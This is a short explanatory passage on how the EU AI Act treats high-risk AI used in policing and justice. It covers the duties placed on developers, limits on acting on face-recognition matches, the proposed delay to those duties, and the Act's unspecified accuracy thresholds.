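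Other tools for forecasting reoffending or judging the reliability of evidence count as high-risk. They are legal, but their developers must manage risks, document the system, declare its accuracy and allow for human oversight. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based on the match alone, a restriction similar to the lead-only rules of American police departments. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing.

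The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. It does not specify the thresholds, require calibration, or connect the thresholds with any standard of proof. A developer could choose a minimum AUC as its test, but AUC does not measure calibration.
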